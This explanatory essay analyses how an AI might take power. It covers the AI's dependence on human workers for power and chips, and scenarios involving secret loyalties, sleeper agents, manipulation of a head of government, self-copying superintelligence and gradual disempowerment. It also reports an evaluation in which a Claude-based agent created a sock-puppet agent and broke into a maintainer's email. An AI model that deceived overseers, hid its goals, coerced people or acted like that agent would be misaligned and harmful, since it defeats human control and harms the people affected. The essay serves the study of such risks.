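An AI with an army of robots would still need electricity, repairs and new chips, and people currently provide all three. It would run out of electricity first. A data centre that loses power can usually run on backup generators for a few days at most. Gas and coal plants need regular fuel deliveries. A nuclear reactor can run for more than a year without refuelling, but it needs operators, and solar farms need someone to maintain the lines that connect them to the data centre.

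Broken equipment would be a slower problem. If 9% of a data centre's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would be left after seven years, although a cooling fault could stop the whole building much sooner. New chips are the hardest equipment to obtain, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Those factories depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, which relies on a long chain of specialised suppliers.

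An AI that disabled human society before it could replace these workers would therefore soon disable itself. It would need many more people than the staff of the data centres, because technicians and chip engineers depend on other people for food, housing and medical care, but it would not need all eight billion.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers first and that fully autonomous robot factories will come later, because directing people requires better thinking but not better robots. If so, there will be a period when AI can plan almost anything but still needs people to do the physical work.

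### Ways around the dependence

An AI could rely on people's labour without having their support. The AI managers at Andon Labs' shops already hire people for physical work, and those people want wages, whatever they think of AI. Power station workers have an even stronger reason to keep working, because their own homes and hospitals use the same electricity. To cut off an AI without cutting off everyone else, they would have to know where it was running and get the right people to act. If it had copies in many places, they would face a coordination problem much like the one officers face when deciding whether to join a coup. But the AI would still have to keep the cooperation of people at every site it needed.

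Governments might also give an AI control of weapons without intending to give it power. Davidson and colleagues expect competition between armed forces to encourage automation and rushed safeguards. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a hostile rival quickly buys robots to replace its soldiers. Its officials train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about an army of machines loyal to one leader, but an AI with its own aims could benefit from the same haste if it controlled the robots.

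Ukraine shows how quickly a threatened country can adopt ground robots. The number of its military units using them rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026, according to War on the Rocks. The robots still need people to operate and repair them, so an AI that took control of them could not use them for long without replacing those people or keeping their cooperation.

Coercion is a third possibility. An AI that was good at hacking could threaten to disrupt hospitals or payments unless people cooperated. Davidson and colleagues also warn that attackers could take over military robots already in service. But a threat would alert people and give the owners of data centres a reason to switch the AI off. Serious damage to the electricity grid or the banks could also interrupt the AI's own supplies. Threats are better suited to extracting a single concession than years of skilled work,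 because a chip engineer working under threat can make deliberate mistakes that may be hard to tell from honest ones.

### Which kinds of work are disappearing fastest

The need for people to carry supplies under fire is shrinking fastest, at least in Ukraine. The need for people to steer the robots has only begun to shrink, and more mechanics may be needed as fleets expand. Manual work in general will probably take longer to automate. Todd's figures and his reader's objection suggest that expanding robot production would take five to 20 years, mostly after robots had become skilful enough to replace people.

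Mission counts alone are a poor measure of this, because they can rise elevenfold while every robot still has an operator and a mechanic. More useful measures exist for each kind of work:

| People still needed | What to measure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Share of missions that robots complete without a human steering | One reported trip of nearly 20 km, in November 2026 |
| Mechanics | How long an armed robot can work between services | 48 hours, in late 2025 |
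| Infantry | Fall in the number of soldiers needed at the front | Up to 30% hoped for in 2026 |
| Manual workers | Humanoid robots produced each year | Perhaps 10,000, in early 2025 |

The most informative measure of whether an AI could maintain itself would be how long a power station or chip factory could run with nobody on site and no human-made parts arriving. An AI would need people until the last job was automated, because a chip factory that had automated everything except pump repair would still stop when its pumps failed.

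## Scenario analyses of how an AI could gain power

No AI has tried to take over a country or run a chip factory without people, so researchers cannot count attempts and successes as scholars have done for coups. Instead, they use scenario analysis, in which they describe a chain of steps from the present to some outcome and argue that each step is possible. In one chain from *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, AI becomes more capable and then widely used, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive.

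A scenario analysis is an argument rather than a measurement. Extra detail tends to make a scenario more convincing, but every extra step makes it less likely. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. Finding the flaw in one scenario is only mildly reassuring, because there may be other routes to power. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each would have a 26% chance of producing at least one takeover. Real routes are not independent, since most require AI to become far more capable than it is now.

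The best-developed accounts differ mainly in whose help the AI needs.

### An AI workforce loyal to one person

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and can operate robots. They think an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They argue that such AI would make coups easier in three ways.

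Leaders could replace officials, engineers and soldiers with AI that obeys them alone. This might happen without a plot. In one scenario, a company trains the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction, and managers reject further ethical limits because they would harm productivity. The AI then carries out unethical but legal instructions, including some that later make a coup possible. In another, a popular president demands that AI throughout the government put his directives first, with only minimal checks that they are legal. Officials resign in protest, but he still replaces human staff with AI.

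AI could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. A chief executive could order the AI that does his company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until AI with the same hidden loyalty controlled an army's weapons. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, describes a longer scenario of this kind, in which loyal AI helps an executive neutralise competitors through government-ordered mergers. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But Davidson and colleagues consider the deception of AI models in 2025 basic and easy to discover, and think that inserting a secret loyalty unnoticed would have been very difficult then because it took so much technical work.

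The third danger is that a few people might have much better AI than everyone else. In one scenario, most military staff rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters with exclusive access to the best hacking tools take control of it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and its outcome is already settled. In Singh's theory, a general's radio broadcast serves the same purpose. The adviser might be more convincing than a general, because officers consult it every day. But they would receive its advice privately, so it would also have to persuade each officer that the others had received the same message.

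All three dangers begin with someone who already has authority over a company, an army or a government, so they benefit a human plotter first. An AI acting for its own ends could keep the power only if the plotter misjudged it. Davidson and colleagues think someone might attempt a coup without realizing that the AI helping him was only pretending to share his goals. The coup might succeed until the AI seized power for itself.

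The plotter would struggle to stop the AI from taking power for itself. Most people would oppose his coup, so he could not ask many of them to check the AI, and he would have dismissed the soldiers and officials who might have resisted it. An AI that trained its own successors could presumably also make them loyal to itself instead of to him.

This account is weakest on deployment. Armed forces would have to adopt machines that can fight without soldiers, whereas the robots in Ukraine still need operators and mechanics. Testers would also have to miss hidden loyalties that they have every reason to look for. Davidson and colleagues reply that a crisis could rush deployment, and that a company far ahead of its rivals might be the only one competent to test its own AI.

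### Working through a head of government

One argument is that executive power is the easiest route to control, and that drone armies and other new mechanisms matter less. Nearly every state has one leader who controls its security forces, and in an emergency people usually obey him even when his orders may be illegal. An AI that persuaded or manipulated such a leader could use his army, police and intelligence services without having to build anything. With his help it could obtain more computing power and sabotage rivals. Later it could get rid of him, or give him what he wanted and keep everything else. Pizarro used a cruder version of this method when he ruled through a captive Inca emperor.

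The leader would need few active supporters, because most officials will do nothing if each of his steps is ambiguous and resistance is risky. The podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025) describes a similar process, close to a self-coup, which Davidson calls an executive coup. A head of state removes the checks on his power one at a time, for instance by undermining judicial independence, so there may be no single moment when the coup happens. China's leader already faces few such checks, so he would mainly need more obedient subordinates, which AI could supply.

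AI may strengthen presidents even if nobody is plotting to seize power. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, argues that data centres and AI models are easier to control centrally than the skills of millions of workers, today's largest source of wealth. In Executive Functions, a newsletter about presidential power, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein observes that managing the executive branch consists largely of writing memos and sending emails. AI agents can increasingly do this work. A president might then be able to check whether every agency was following his instructions, instead of relying on officials who can delay or quietly ignore them.

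For an AI with its own aims, the weakest step is getting one particular person to do what it wants. A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* objected that much of the research is about nudging large groups of people, and that nobody had explained how an AI would go from that to persuading individuals to do specific things. The persuasion experiments don't show how either, because none of them tested lasting obedience.

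A leader who already wanted more power, and often asked an AI how to get it, would need little persuading. The AI could give the leader good advice for years. The hard part would be taking power from the leader at the end, because the army would obey the leader. That would be much easier if the army consisted of machines the AI controlled.

### An AI with no human allies

Some researchers think a sufficiently capable AI would not need a plotter or a president to gain power. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out this view for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *The Problem*. Their co-authors include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability, and will probably soon become superintelligent, meaning substantially better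 than people at everything, including science, business and war. They think a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if anyone builds one with methods like today's.

They use the board game Go as evidence that human ability is not a natural limit. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten a professional in a match to never losing one against the best. An AI with a comparable lead in science and war would not need anyone to fight for it or to believe in its right to rule. Kokotajlo argued from the example of the conquistadors that a takeover might require a much smaller lead.

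The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, has described a more concrete version, which *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises. A swarm of AI agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take control of the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government.

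One recent episode suggests how an AI might invent supporters. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's description of an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the code's maintainer got in its way, the Claude agent created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. The agent was trying to complete an assigned challenge, not gain power, but it responded to human opposition by faking public support, much as coup plotters do in radio broadcasts.

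The weakest step is the one from controlling computers to controlling the physical world. Until robots could do all the work, the AI would depend on people to run power stations and chip factories. Go is also an unusually favourable example, because an AI can practise the game against itself millions of times under fixed rules, but it cannot rehearse overthrowing a government that way.

Christiano responds to the second point in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview. He argues that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience, and that even one trained entirely inside a data centre might be too capable for people to compete with or control. On the first point, an AI could pay or deceive workers until it had enough robots, but the workers could stop work if they found out its plans.

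### People hand over control and nobody seizes it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe how people could permanently lose control without any AI trying to take it. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Less visibly, these systems also need human work, so neglecting people for long would harm the systems too.

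AI would weaken people's influence over both companies and states. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and the influence those wages give them over what companies produce. A company that insists on close human supervision falls behind competitors that let AI decide. A state that taxes AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some oil states can ignore theirs.

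Culture would also lose a safeguard, because ideas that AI systems pass to one another could survive however much they harmed people. In the past, ideas that ruined a community tended to die out with it.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that using one of these systems to correct another only moves the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens who once funded the state would depend on its payments. The state would gain leverage over them as they lost leverage over it. People might stay rich while losing influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, they could no longer obtain basic necessities because competition from AI activity had priced them out of land and energy.

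In this account, AI gains power without any step being a power grab, and every AI might be doing exactly what its owner asked. Company law and bans on AI personhood would do little to prevent this, since directors and ministers could keep their posts while approving whatever AI recommended.

The account's weakest assumption is that people will see their influence shrinking for years, while they still have votes, and fail to stop it. Kulveit and his co-authors think each country or company would be afraid to slow down alone. That is plausible for companies, but governments have sometimes agreed to restrain competition. The paper also proposes early warnings, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts also assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their place in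 society. A country in which most people had lost their incomes might be too unstable to keep building data centres.

Others dispute that the outcome would be bad. In a comment on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, one critic distinguishes AIs that take power by force from AIs that people willingly put in charge through legal and economic processes. He considers only the first morally bad. The distinction is fair, but a shareholder may willingly replace his staff with AI, and a minister his officials, without anyone having agreed to the combined result of all such decisions, least of all the people they replaced.

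### The sources of power in each account

An AI can also borrow a source of power, by acting through a person or institution that already has it. On that basis, the four accounts compare as follows:

| | Workforce loyal to one person | Through a head of government | No human allies | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal followers | Bypasses: machines replace them | Borrows the leader's | Bypasses: copies replace them | Bypasses: people cooperate for ordinary reasons |
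| Legitimacy | Borrows the plotter's office, then bypasses it | Borrows the leader's | Bypasses | Borrows that of lawful institutions |
| Charisma | Bypasses | Borrows it if the leader has any | Bypasses | Bypasses |
| Violence | Reproduces it with armed machines | Borrows the state's forces | Reproduces it with its own technology | Borrows automated police and armies |
| Institutional capture | Reproduces it from inside an army or company | Borrows the leader's control | Mostly bypasses, though Christiano's version starts by capturing an AI company | Reproduces the result without a captor |

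No account requires an AI to win a devoted human following of its own, as Jones and Hong did. In two of them, the AI relies throughout on legitimacy borrowed from a human leader, and in a third it does so at the start. The AI can lose that legitimacy if the leader dies, falls from office or changes his mind.

### Rival AIs, AI defenders and stable democracies

Davidson and colleagues agree that rival AIs could keep each other in check, and recommend that armies buy AI from several independent companies and have these systems monitor one another. But they doubt that the balance would last. The first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead, or a government might merge the leading projects for security. Rival AIs could also make a deal at people's expense, although the game experiments are somewhat reassuring here, since nearly all the models defected when they knew nothing about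 the other player.

Competition between states limits what an AI could gain from capturing one of them. An AI that controlled the US government through a president would still face China, which might lead to a standoff. But competition does not protect against gradual disempowerment, because it drives people to hand control to AIs.

Defenders will have AI too, and could use the best hacking systems to fix weaknesses in AI companies and armies before anyone else has comparable tools. Davidson and colleagues also suggest training AI to alert outside bodies when somebody asks for help with a coup, and fitting autonomous weapons with an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. But defenders have to trust their AI. If a single project is far ahead, the AI that audits its models for secret loyalties may come from the same project and have the same loyalties.

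A leader could remove many of these safeguards, but Davidson and colleagues think the safeguards would still help, because many people seize power only when an easy opportunity arises. Coup statistics make this plausible, since plotters seem to act mostly when their prospects are good.

A more serious objection is that armies in rich democracies have very rarely attempted coups. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and to each soldier's expectation that the others are loyal too. If they are right, the record is good evidence about the next few years, while soldiers are still human, but poor evidence about a state that has replaced them with AI.

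Those who regard executive power as the easiest route argue that Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan all hollowed out working electoral systems without using troops, so military coups are the wrong thing to count. They also think that rapid progress in AI would weaken the restraints on elected leaders. A president behaves partly because he will face voters in two years, and partly because his opponents may one day do to him what he does to them. Both reasons would matter less if AI could settle who holds power within months. Court cases and elections would then be too slow to stop him, and he might be afraid to hand such powerful technology to a successor.

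Democracies have survived wars and other grave threats with their institutions intact, but in most of those cases they had a clear external enemy, and people expected normal politics to resume afterwards. In an AI transition, there might be no such enemy, and people might not expect a return to normal politics.

### Christiano's warning and more sceptical forecasts

In November 2026, Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto in a series organised by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened by warning that the risk of AI taking over within three years is high, which he called his most important sentence. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", so that anyone who wanted to stop them, even President Trump, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American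 military. He said the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but he hopes governments will intervene and make the true figure lower.

Christiano used to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen. He put the risk of a takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply at least a 30% chance that a superintelligence built within the year would also take over within it. He wants AI companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their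 models and research from theft, because if a rival stole a superintelligence, it would be very hard for anyone to slow down.

More sceptical forecasters mostly doubt that AI will advance so quickly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion happens before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. An intelligence explosion is rapid self-improvement that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that this difference is not very large, and that even Erdil's figure warrants a serious plan.

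The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, but that he could not rule it out within nine months. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He still finds the possibility credible enough that he supports a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China.

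These forecasts are judgements by well-informed people, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. They are also mainly about when very capable AI will arrive. If it arrived later, people would have more time to test AI for hidden loyalties and decide whom military machines should obey, but armies and factories would also have more time to automate.

Erdil and Kokotajlo also discussed how AIs would treat people they far outnumbered, and how much weight to give current models' mostly nice behaviour. Good behaviour is some evidence of good aims in a model too weak to gain anything by pretending. This evidence weakens as models improve, because an AI that planned to seize power later would also have reason to behave well now.
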